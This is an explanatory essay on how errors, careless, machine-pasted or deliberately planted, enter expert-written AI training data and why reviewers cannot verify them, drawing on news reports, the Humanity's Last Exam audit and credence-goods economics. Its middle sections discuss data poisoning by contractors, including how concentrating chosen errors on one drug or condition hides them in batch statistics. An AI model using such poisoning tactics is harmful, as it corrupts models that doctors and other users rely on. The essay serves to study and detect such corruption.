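# Errors in expert-written AI training data that reviewers cannot verify

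## How expert-written training data is made and reviewed

Expert-written training data is material that specialists such as programmers, physicians, chemists and lawyers produce for AI models to learn from. AI developers usually buy it through data companies, which recruit the specialists as contractors, pay them by the hour or the task, and send their work to a reviewer before the developer accepts it. Contractors sometimes make careless errors through haste, ignorance or misplaced trust in a tool. They can also plant errors, which means knowingly submitting wrong work as correct. A reviewer who knows less about the subject than the contractor can miss both kinds of error, and the model then learns from them. Data companies rarely publish audits of their datasets, so most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from neighbouring fields such as AI benchmarks, code review and the peer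 review of journal articles.

### Three stages of training

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers start with random settings and adjust them until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. The training text is trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. People wrote most of it for other purposes, and nobody checks it page by page. The resulting model continues text fluently and has absorbed many facts, but it may respond to a medical question with more medical questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

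Supervised fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each of them a task with a model answer. For a question x and an expert's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is smallest when the model gives probability 1 to every token the expert wrote. No term in the formula stands for whether the answer is true. If a demonstration gives a dose twice too high, training raises the probability of that dose.

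In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For early chatbots, developers had people compare pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers can grade computer code more strictly, because a program can run the code and check whether it works. For most other subjects, developers now use rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain, with points for each item. A person or, more often during training, another model applies the rubric. The model being trained makes many attempts at each task, so one rubric may score dozens or hundreds of answers, and a wrong line in it favours wrong answers every time.

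### What the experts write

Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do this work for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, and found that it is divided into narrow tasks. Some workers write rubrics and others grade the rubrics. Some write demonstrations, known in the industry as "golden outputs". Others write out every step that led them to the golden output, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that the model can imitate the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Developers often want only tasks that their current model fails, so contractors spend hours looking for a question it gets wrong.

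Larger projects combine these pieces. In what the data company Mercor calls world-building, a team of bankers or consultants role-plays a firm and writes a hundred or more documents for it, such as emails, slide decks and financial forecasts. A second team uses the documents to set tasks for a model working inside the fictional firm, and writes the rubrics and demonstrations for those tasks. To check whether an answer is right, a reviewer may have to know what is in those documents.

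Programmers also write tasks that come with automatic tests. The contractor writes a problem, a working solution and a set of tests that any other solution must pass, so no person has to check those solutions. According to Dzieza, this is why software engineering was the exception when progress elsewhere seemed to be slowing. The tests are also expert-written data, and a programmer can get them wrong.

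### The path of one item

Suppose a developer finds that its model is bad at drug dosing. Its researchers send a data company a brief asking for several hundred dosing questions, each with a demonstration and a rubric. The researchers know what the data is for and how the model has scored so far. They probably know little pharmacology, which is partly why they need to buy the data.

The data company then looks for doctors. It learns about them from résumés, interviews and short tests, and requirements vary. For one general project, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing asks for a résumé, a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and a brief paid assessment. Applicants need a bachelor's degree and either two or three years of experience or current or recent master's study. Mercor calls the people it hires this way "experts". *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024)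 reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that involved experts and found that researchers often left expertise undefined and rarely looked for any kind beyond formal education and professional certification. A licence to practise medicine is decent evidence that someone can answer dosing questions in general, but weaker evidence that any particular answer is correct.

A doctor who takes the job learns little about its purpose. Dzieza reports that projects run under codenames, managers call the developer only "the client", and contracts forbid workers to describe the work except in general terms. So the doctor sees the instructions, the task form and perhaps the model's failed attempts.

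Say the doctor writes this question. A 78-year-old man who weighs 80 kg has a blood clot in the leg and a serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 2.4 mg/dL. How much enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, should he get? The demonstration first estimates how fast his kidneys clear the drug, using the standard Cockcroft–Gault formula:

(140 − 78) × 80 / (72 × 2.4) ≈ 29 mL per minute

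The usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day. When clearance is below 30 mL per minute, the drug's US label reduces this to once a day, so the answer is 80 mg once daily. The rubric gives points for the clearance estimate, the threshold, the final dose and a warning about bleeding.

At this moment only the doctor knows whether they looked up the label, relied on memory, or pasted the question into a chatbot, which data companies forbid. Mercor contractors told Dzieza that monitoring software tracked their working time to the second and logged everything they did on their computers. A company can use such a log to check that somebody worked for two hours, but not that the threshold is 30.

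The finished work then goes to reviewers. Companies publish little about who they are, what they studied or how long they have for each item. Contractors don't learn much either. One of Dzieza's interviewees spent several hours on each task and knew only about as much as that it then went to workers "somewhere down the digital assembly line". What reviewers can verify depends heavily on their training and time. A generalist can confirm that the form is complete, the prose is clear, the arithmetic gives 29 and the rubric agrees with the demonstration. A pharmacist can also compare the threshold with the label, which takes a few minutes. But two good specialists might disagree about whether this formula suits this patient, or whether he should have this drug at all given his kidney function, because those are matters of clinical judgement.

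Agreement between the rubric and the demonstration is the easiest thing for a reviewer to check, but it is almost no evidence that either is correct, because the same doctor wrote both. If the doctor believes the dose is 80 mg twice a day, or wants the reviewer to believe it, the demonstration will contain that dose and the rubric will award points for it.

Once the reviewer accepts the item, the data company delivers it to the developer in a batch. According to Dzieza, the project then stops until the developer has seen how the data affects the model. The developer may ask for more, ask for something slightly different, or go to another data company. If new instructions make each task take longer than the data company budgeted for, it cuts contractors' pay or presses them to hurry. The developer mainly tests the batch as a whole, for example by checking whether the model's scores on medical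 questions rose. One wrong dose among several hundred will hardly change the average score, and a batch with a few bad items can still improve the model.

Finally, the item is used in training as one of many thousands, and usually nobody reads it again. By then the doctor may have moved to another project or left the platform. If the model later recommends the wrong dose, its developer has to trace the behaviour back to the batch, then to the item, and then to a contractor who never knew whose model it was for.

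### The size of the trade

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as labour middlemen. Of these, Mercor has the most financial data publicly available. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, put Mercor's annualised revenue at $75 million in February 2025 and $450 million that October. By July 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, was putting it above $2 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍*, 2026). In November 2026 the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

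Foody (2026) claims in Mercor's funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that the company's network has more than five million experts. Far fewer are working at any one time. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article by Lora Kelley reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day. Those contractors are under 1% of the network, and they earn an average of about $133 a day, so the work is probably intermittent or a side job for most of them. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) likewise reports that tens of thousands of experts, including doctors and lawyers, have part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

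Pay varies widely. The highest rates in the news are advertised ones. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on what recruiters were offering in October. AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, covers the wider market. It collects listings from the data companies' own sites and earns commission on some referrals. On 5 December 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* page (2026) showed 4,968 open jobs at a median of $50 an hour. The site covers programming work separately in *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) and compares platforms in *The AI Training Rate Card*.

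| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance | $24 on the lowest-paying platform, $300 on the highest | AITraining.jobs |
| Coding | typically $35–140, median $60 | AITraining.jobs |
| Generalist writing questions and answers | $50–60 | Mercor |
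| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta | $21, then $16 for the same job | Dzieza |

All of these are offered rates except the last row, which a worker on the project reported. Within law, medicine and finance, the highest rate is more than twelve times the lowest. Some of that gap must come from grouping very different jobs together, but it also means that work described as written by "a medical expert" could reflect quite different levels of skill and care.

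### From crowds to specialists

Dzieza traces ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of people whom companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired to write sample replies and grade those the model produced. Much of that work needed good English and common sense rather than specialist knowledge. Feedbagel's *How AI Startups Like Mercor Are Capitalizing on the AI Data Boom* reports that at the start of 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor, then a small automated recruiting firm, for 1,200 software engineers, an early sign of the shift toward specialists. Specialists have since joined platforms that started with other kinds of work. Experts now make up 30% of participants on one of them, the British data-work platform Prolific, according to PYMNTS.

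Developers turned to experts partly because general graders had taught models about as much as they could. Dzieza writes that training on their judgements produced chatbots that were very good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful. That is roughly what one would expect if the graders could judge tone better than substance. Automatic tests avoided this problem for code, and developers set out to build something similar for finance, law or advertising by paying professionals to write down exactly what good work contains. The models' progress also increased the need for experts, because questions that a model still gets wrong tend to be ones that few people can answer. One contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers on even obscure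 theories and languages.

This makes review harder, because a useful second opinion has to come from somebody who could have written the answer. When the task was to mark the pedestrians in a photograph, any worker on the platform could check any other, so a company could give the same photograph to five workers and keep the majority answer. Five generalists could only guess at the enoxaparin dose. People who could write the answer are scarce even on a large platform. Foody counts more than 800 distinct occupations in the United States. If Mercor's 30,000 active contractors were spread evenly across them, each occupation would have about 38 people, and an occupation is still a broad category. Dzieza describes developers who start by asking for chemists and then want only organic chemists. The real distribution is surely uneven, with plenty of programmers and very few specialists in most other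 fields. The company also needs those few specialists most for writing new items, so the time they spend on review reduces how much they can write. Contractors mostly can't ask a colleague informally whether an answer looks right either, since their agreements forbid them to discuss the details.

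## Deliberate, careless and machine-written errors

Suppose the enoxaparin demonstration reaches its reviewer with the wrong answer, 80 mg twice a day. Four different doctors could have written the same text. The first knows that the right dose is once a day and writes twice a day anyway. The second misremembers the kidney threshold as 20 mL per minute. The third never worked out the answer and pasted in a chatbot's. The fourth knows the label but disagrees with it here, because a clearance estimated at 29 could really be 31, and an undertreated clot can kill.

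Only the doctor who knew the right dose and submitted another as correct made a deliberate error. The doctor who misremembered the threshold made a careless one. The doctor who disagrees with the drug label may not have made an error, because competent colleagues might take the same view. That doctor's demonstration would mislead mainly if it left out what the label recommends.

"Machine-written" describes who wrote an answer rather than whether it is true, so a machine-written error can also be careless or deliberate. The doctor who pasted from a chatbot deceived the data company about authorship, and would have done so even if the chatbot had been right. A wrong answer is a careless error if the doctor never checked it, and a planted one if the doctor noticed the mistake and submitted it anyway. Pasted answers are probably wrong more often in this work than elsewhere, because developers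 often want only questions that their current model gets wrong, and a chatbot of similar ability will tend to get them wrong too.

A planted error is a wrong item that its author believes to be wrong, whatever the motive and however small the harm. Because the item must actually be wrong, a saboteur who is mistaken about the right dose and submits it by accident has not planted an error.

### Hard cases

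A lawyer writing a model legal memo cites a case from memory. She suspects that the court decided it the other way but doesn't look it up. She doesn't know that the citation is wrong, so it isn't planted, but "careless" seems too kind if she avoided looking so as not to find out. Criminal courts often treat this kind of deliberate avoidance as knowledge. Here it probably makes more sense to ask how sure she was that the citation was wrong. If she was 95% sure, submitting it was hardly different from planting it, while at 30% it was ordinary corner-cutting. Any cut-off between the two is arbitrary, and nobody else can measure her confidence.

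Suppose a chemist finds that the client's rubric gives points for a reaction mechanism she thinks is false, and she writes it into her demonstration so that the item will pass. If she is right about the chemistry and keeps quiet, this is a planted error, although she means no harm. If she attaches a note about the problem, she is no longer presenting the mechanism as correct, and the client can decide what to do. Real instructions have put people in a similar position. Fortune (2023) reported that guidelines for contractors rating answers from Google's Bard chatbot did not require them to "perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated as a minor flaw. It would be odd to accuse a rater of sabotage for following the guidelines despite knowing the right year.

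Suppose a programmer notices, after the deadline has passed, that his solution crashes when the input is empty, and submits it without mentioning this. He made the error carelessly, but it became a planted error when he knowingly submitted it. He only left in a flaw he happened to find, so it will look like any other careless bug. Someone who wants to damage a model can instead decide what to get wrong. The narrower term "chosen error" means a planted error whose author decided what would be wrong.

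### Reported cases

Machine-written text is the best documented of these problems. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reports that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which gave the workforce on such projects as more than ten thousand. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and were constantly fired for it. Another admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This evidence doesn't establish a rate, and one contractor's statement that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%.

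The documents also set out how reviewers should look for machine-written work. Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the documents consider unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They watch for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, and are instructed to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They also may not explain their suspicions to the contractor, because that would make AI use easier to hide. A reviewer who knows no chemistry can use these signs to judge who wrote the text, but they reveal very little about whether the chemistry is right.

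Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the extract in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

An older episode at Scale AI seems to have been worse. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes internal documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, about Bulba Experts, a programme in which specialists were supposed to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with spam, which the documents describe as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager said nobody checked whether contributors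 had the degrees clients required, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Former contractors said many spammers got paid. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Its supervisors were advised to use an AI detector, the kind of tool that reviewers on the OpenAI projects may no longer use.

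A small experiment from the same period suggests that pasting can be common when nobody is checking for it. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology hired 44 people online, looked for signs of ChatGPT in their submissions, and estimated that AI had done 33–46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. These were general crowd workers in 2023, so the figure is weak evidence of what doctors or chemists do now.

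There is much less evidence of deliberate damage. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. This is one anonymous person's account, and the effect on any model is unknown. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but added, in the fuller quotation on Slashdot, that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". The contractor was also rating responses, which limits a saboteur to answers that a model has already produced, whereas someone writing a demonstration can make a false claim that no model would have come up with, and argue for it.

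Brief news and web searches found no publicly confirmed case of an expert planting errors in demonstrations, though a more thorough search might. The Scale AI spam comes closest. People who submitted gibberish must have known it was worthless, but many of them weren't experts, and they apparently wanted to be paid rather than to teach a model anything false.

A case becomes public only if somebody notices the error, establishes that its author knew it was wrong, and tells outsiders. Contracts forbid contractors to discuss the work in detail, and a data company is unlikely to want its customers to hear about it. Suppose that only one in a thousand experts who plant errors is ever exposed. If 100 experts had planted errors, there would be a 90% chance of hearing about none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With 3,000, the chance would be 5%. On that assumption, the lack of public cases is decent evidence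 against sabotage by thousands of experts but almost none against sabotage by a few dozen. *Mess AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about corrupting training data, suggests that most successful projects of this kind are probably secret. They may be, but there would also be no public cases if nobody had tried.

### Motives

Saving effort is the motive with by far the most evidence. It explains most of the Scale AI spam and the contractor who told Cox that they "just needed a little boost". Time limits make it worse. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the data company Appen, said that contractors checking Bard's answers could get two minutes to verify something that would take 15, according to Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023). Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes a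 rater of Google's AI whose time limit shrank from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. These people were rating answers rather than writing demonstrations, but the pressure is similar. It causes careless errors among people trying to do the job properly, and it tempts others to submit work they know is bad. A contractor who only wants to finish early doesn't care what the model learns and would be happy if the answer were right.

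Resentment at training a replacement is common, but there is little sign that it leads to sabotage. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* quotes one of Dzieza's interviewees, a writer who had lost her work to ChatGPT and was then offered a job training a model to do that work. The idea depressed her, but she accepted because she needed the money. *Human Resources Director* reports that Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, concluded that "my job is actually making this more of a monster" and left for a job in sales. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian passage in which ten of Google's AI trainers said they had grown disillusioned with the work and thought the product unsafe. Perez Sands also found that the model no longer needed her corrections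 after about a week, which would give some contractors a financial reason to slow it down. None of these accounts mentions anyone doing so or planting errors.

Experiments on this motive have mostly studied withholding. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 US workers one of two short videos about what AI can do in the workplace. Only one version explained that companies can train these systems on data from monitoring their employees. People who saw it reported being more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to avoid documenting their work. The participants came from Prolific, where many earn extra income from surveys, so the researchers could also ask about paid data work. Those who had seen the explanation were less willing to let their answers train an AI survey-taker, and wanted more money for a longer survey designed for that purpose. This suggests a resentful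 contractor may ask for a higher rate or turn the job down.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something similar when people decided about their own work. They gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own occupation, then asked whether an organisation could reuse what they had written. Of those told that the users would be other professionals, 30 of 31 agreed, compared with 23 of 30 when the users would be AI systems. Participants could refuse openly and still collect their fee. A contractor who refuses loses the pay, and so might see spoiling a demonstration as a way to refuse and still be paid. Neither experiment tested whether anyone would do that. Cullen and Perez-Truglia, in *Creating AI Coworkers*, have registered a trial at a large consulting firm that gives half the employees credit for the AI agents they train. It runs until July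 2027 and has no results yet, and it also concerns employees rather than contractors.

A contractor has little self-interested reason to sabotage training data. In the economic model that Cullen and colleagues use, workers' contributions can partly substitute for one another in training the AI. If the same is true of Mercor's 30,000 contractors, one person's spoiled items will barely delay the AI, while that person alone risks dismissal. Sabotage therefore makes more sense as an expression of anger than as a way to save one's job, though this argument is weaker in a tiny specialty where one expert writes much of the data.

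Some employees in China have gone beyond refusing. Caixin Global's *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* (2026) describes a tool called anti-distillation.skill, which replaces the core insights in employees' knowledge documents with "correct but useless nonsense" while the employee privately keeps the real expertise. It drew more than four million views, though this doesn't show how many people used it. Koki Xu, who made a tool of this kind, had considered writing an op-ed but decided that a tool to push back would be more useful, according to Futurism, citing MIT Technology Review. The nonsense contains nothing false, so it isn't a planted error, but the employee does pass it off as better than it is. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had identified this sort of "knowledge hiding" at work well before AI assistants,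 and that recent studies link it to the threat of automation.

Protest is a different motive, since a protester may want AI to be worse even when their own job is safe. The contractor who chose the worst answers told Cox that they had felt guilty about the work at the start, which would fit this motive. A loose movement also favours corrupting AI training data. TechRadar's *The Poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* connects it to artists' and authors' anger about how companies use their work, and expresses doubt that it will solve anything in the long run. The one plan quoted in *Mess AI* involves putting documents on the open web, where anybody can publish. It shows that some people want to corrupt training data, but not that any of them have taken jobs as expert contractors.

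Payment by an outside party is the motive with the least evidence, and for now it is only a possibility. *Data poisoning for dummies*, another forum post, lists corporate and state espionage among the possible incentives for insiders to corrupt data, but gives no example. A rival company or a foreign government could have a reason to pay a contractor to corrupt data, and a contractor who accepted would have a reason to do it carefully.

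### Inferring intent

A reviewer who finds a wrong item can seldom tell which kind of error it is. Suppose that 5% of the items in a batch contain careless errors and 0.1% contain planted ones. Then about 2% of the wrong items are planted (0.1 / 5.1). If an error looks suspicious in a way that is five times as common among planted errors as among careless ones, the chance that it was planted rises only to about 9%. The real rates are unknown, but as long as careless errors are much more common than planted ones, most suspicious-looking errors will be careless.

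It may be unclear whose intent is in question, because the expert named on an item may never have seen it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which people want because platforms pay more in Europe than in poorer countries. Companies also misjudge people. Internal files from Scale AI listed some contractors as cheating and others as "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

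Deliberate errors are easier to tell from careless ones in a larger set, because chosen errors have a different statistical pattern from random ones. The contractor who spoke to Cox described both kinds of behaviour. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If 5% of the ratings come from people clicking at random, the overall figure falls to 78.5%. If that 5% comes from people who always pick the worse answer, it falls to 76%. The second drop is larger because deliberately wrong ratings cancel out some of the honest ones, whereas random ratings only dilute them.

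The same goes for numbers in demonstrations. If slips are independent, with an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average of n of them is typically within about σ/√n of zero, so it shrinks as the developer buys more data. But if an author raises every dose by b, the average error stays at b however many of these items the developer buys.

Someone who inserts errors deliberately also chooses where to put them. In a batch of 500 dosing questions, ten for each of 50 drugs, ten wrong answers placed at random would leave about 40 drugs with no errors and few with more than one. If all ten were put on a single drug, every demonstration for that drug would be wrong, but the batch's error rate would still be 2%. TechRadar gives the example of a medical assistant whose advice is excellent except on one condition.

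Finally, an author who has decided on a wrong answer in advance can write an explanation that leads to it. When a doctor instead makes a careless slip in the last line of a dose calculation, the earlier steps usually still point to the right dose, and a careful reader can see the mismatch.

These patterns help to separate deliberate errors from random slips, but not from sincere false beliefs. A doctor who believes the threshold is 20 will make the same mistake with every patient between 20 and 30, always giving too much of the drug, and will explain it coherently. Machine-written errors can form patterns too. If several contractors consult the same chatbot, they may all submit the same wrong answer, which a reviewer could mistake for independent confirmation or a conspiracy.

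To show that an error was planted, a company needs evidence of what the author knew. An admission or a message to a colleague would be enough. If the author is a doctor, a record of them applying the correct threshold to a similar patient the day before might also be enough, although they may have looked it up only once and then forgotten it.

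## What it means that an error cannot be verified

A reviewer who calls an answer unverifiable could mean that checking it would cost too much, that they don't know enough to check it, or that the field has no settled answer to check it against. A bigger budget solves the first problem and a better-qualified reviewer solves the second, but neither will settle a question on which the best experts still disagree.

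### Cost, knowledge and unsettled questions

A program that moves money between bank accounts might pass every test its author supplied but lose a payment when two transfers reach the same account within a few microseconds of each other. An engineer who specialises in timing bugs could find this error, perhaps after two days of reading the code and running it under heavy load. If the data company pays for only twenty minutes of review, the error is too costly to find, even though everyone would agree that losing a payment is wrong.

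*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a large set of expert-written exam questions. One described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye, and asked where in the brain the damage was. The official answer was the reticular formation, a diffuse network running through the brainstem, but the correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. A neurologist would probably notice the error in seconds, while a reviewer with a doctorate in chemistry might find the official answer plausible. More time would help that reviewer only if they used it to learn some neuroanatomy.

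Suppose a legal demonstration advises an employer that it can enforce a non-compete clause against an employee it dismissed without cause. Lower courts in the employer's state have ruled both ways, and the state's highest court has never decided the question. Two excellent employment lawyers could spend a month reviewing the advice and still disagree about whether it is correct.

Suppose a chemist writes, based on her own unpublished work, that a certain reaction gives mainly one of two possible products. Another chemist in the same specialty may be able to guess whether she is right, but can be sure only by running the reaction, which takes a laboratory and a week.

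The same item can be unverifiable for different reasons, depending on who reviews it and for how long:

| Item | Generalist, 20 minutes | Specialist, 20 minutes | Specialist, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: rare timing bug | lacks the knowledge | too costly | can find it |
| Medicine: site of the nerve damage | lacks the knowledge | can check it | can check it |
| Science: unpublished reaction result | lacks the knowledge | too costly | can repeat the experiment |
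| Law: question on which courts are split | lacks the knowledge | unsettled | unsettled |

A generalist reviewer can't easily tell whether a question is open or whether they just don't know the answer, because it takes a specialist to establish that specialists disagree.

Whether reviewers can verify an item can also change over time. Once the state's highest court rules on the clause, any lawyer with access to a case database can check the memo in minutes, and a memo that took the losing side is now wrong although nobody has edited it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who introduced those exam questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, ask for law questions to be tied to a particular time, which avoids some of these changes. Automatic tests and machine-checked proofs can also make an item verifiable by reducing the work needed to check it.

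An error rate is hard to define when the question is unsettled. If nobody knows whether the memo's conclusion is right, nobody can say whether to count it in p, the share of items that are wrong, and a catch rate for it makes no sense. But if the memo says the law is clear, a competent employment lawyer can still mark that claim as false. A demonstration that explains the split between the courts is therefore much easier to verify than one that picks a side.

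Developers might not need to remove every item without a settled answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious items in benchmarks, the question sets used to measure what AI models can do. Some had no stable single best answer, for example because the answer depended on a convention or two responses were almost equally good. The paper argues that such items make poor test questions but may still be usable for training a model on people's preferences, because the noise averages out over many examples. That seems right if contributors lean in different directions, but it would fail in a small specialty where one expert writes most of the items and always takes the same side.

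### Credence goods

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even afterwards. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named this category in 1973, adding it to an existing classification. For example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never find out whether the old one was faulty, whereas a shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and can judge a wine by drinking it.

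*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions of the credence good. In the first, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer also used in their 2006 survey of the field, buyers don't know what they need but do notice whether it worked. A driver, for example, can't diagnose a car but can tell whether it runs. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with food sold as organic. An AI developer buying demonstrations is more like the organic shopper. It wants correct doses, but it can't tell from the text it receives or from the model's average score whether a particular dose is correct.

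A seller of credence goods can cheat by doing too little, by doing more than the buyer needs, or by charging for work they didn't do. All three have rough equivalents in training data. A doctor can guess a threshold instead of looking it up, pad an answer with unnecessary detail to fill paid hours, or bill for a check they never made.

Dulleck and colleagues tested what keeps sellers honest in an experiment in which 936 students played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. In each round the buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller learned which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems. An expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. Having the problem fixed was worth 10 points to the buyer. The seller posted a price for each treatment in whole points, and if the buyer declined to trade, each received 1.6 points.

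With no further rules, a purely selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the high price. At a price of P, this earns the seller P − 2 points, while giving the expensive treatment would earn P − 6. A buyer who expects this values the treatment at 5 points on average, because it will work only half the time. The buyer will pay at most 3 points, since that leaves 2, which is better than declining, while paying 4 would leave only 1, which is worse. At a price of 3 the seller earns 1 point and would rather not trade, so standard theory predicts that the market collapses.

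The researchers then added two rules, separately and together. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that would fix the problem. Under what they call verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment the seller had given, so the seller couldn't charge for the expensive one while providing the cheap one. The buyer still couldn't see which one was needed. In theory either rule is enough. With verifiability, for instance, a seller can post prices of 6 and 10, which give a profit of 4 points on either treatment and so remove the reason to cheat.

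In practice, only liability worked. In the basic version of the market, it raised the rate of trade from about half to more than 80%, and the share of possible gains achieved from below 20% to above 80%. Verifiability alone made no significant difference. The rate of undertreatment, where a buyer with a serious problem got the cheap treatment, was 60% under verifiability and 53% with neither rule. Most sellers posted prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and many of them then provided it. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had little effect. Competition lowered prices but, without liability, didn't make the market more efficient.

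The weak effect of verifiability is the finding that carries over best. Data companies have a similar tool in the software they use to monitor contractors. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that such logs lead to careful work when a quick guess pays as well as a proper check. It also suggests that cheating is far from universal. With neither rule in force, 27% of sellers gave buyers the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds, although they would have earned more by cheating.

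Liability is harder to apply to training data. In the laboratory, the rules of the game prevented sellers from undertreating anyone. A data company could refuse to pay for wrong answers, but somebody would first have to show that they were wrong. This is feasible for the bank program if the company funds two days of work, but impossible for the legal memo until a court rules.

The buyers in the experiment also saw their earnings after every round, so they soon knew whether a treatment had worked. A developer doesn't learn whether a single demonstration worked. The sellers always knew what the buyer needed, at no cost. But a doctor can be sincerely mistaken about a dose, and a strict liability rule would punish that doctor too, which might drive careful people away from difficult questions. Finally, the students were playing for money. Losing a fee would deter somebody who wants to save effort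 more than it would deter somebody who wants the model to learn something false.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was reviewed

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-measured example of expert-written material that reviewers struggled to verify. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the benchmark in 2025, with 2,500 very hard questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author.

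Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 of these defeated the models and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in relevant fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers commented on each question and helped its author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose from the questions with good ratings.

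Neither round required anyone to confirm that the answer was right. Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they didn't have to verify the author's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. Checking a question meant to defeat the best models would usually take longer. The organisers acknowledged this limitation and, after releasing the exam, invited the public to report errors, in effect leaving the full check to readers.

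### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. It used human experts and its own AI research tools, and published a smaller set of questions that had passed, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

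One disputed question asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampoule after puncture in a sterile environment, meaning how long a pharmacist may keep using it. The official answer is one hour, and its author cited chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the American standard for preparing sterile drugs. The author agreed that immediate use is best practice but insisted that the written limit is one hour, not "immediately".

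FutureHouse read the same chapter and couldn't find support for this. In its reading, the one-hour limit covers single-dose vials, and a pharmacist must use an opened ampoule at once. An independent expert agreed. Judging by the question's wording, the author may have had the rule for vials in mind, since a needle punctures a vial's rubber stopper, whereas people open a glass ampoule by snapping off its neck.

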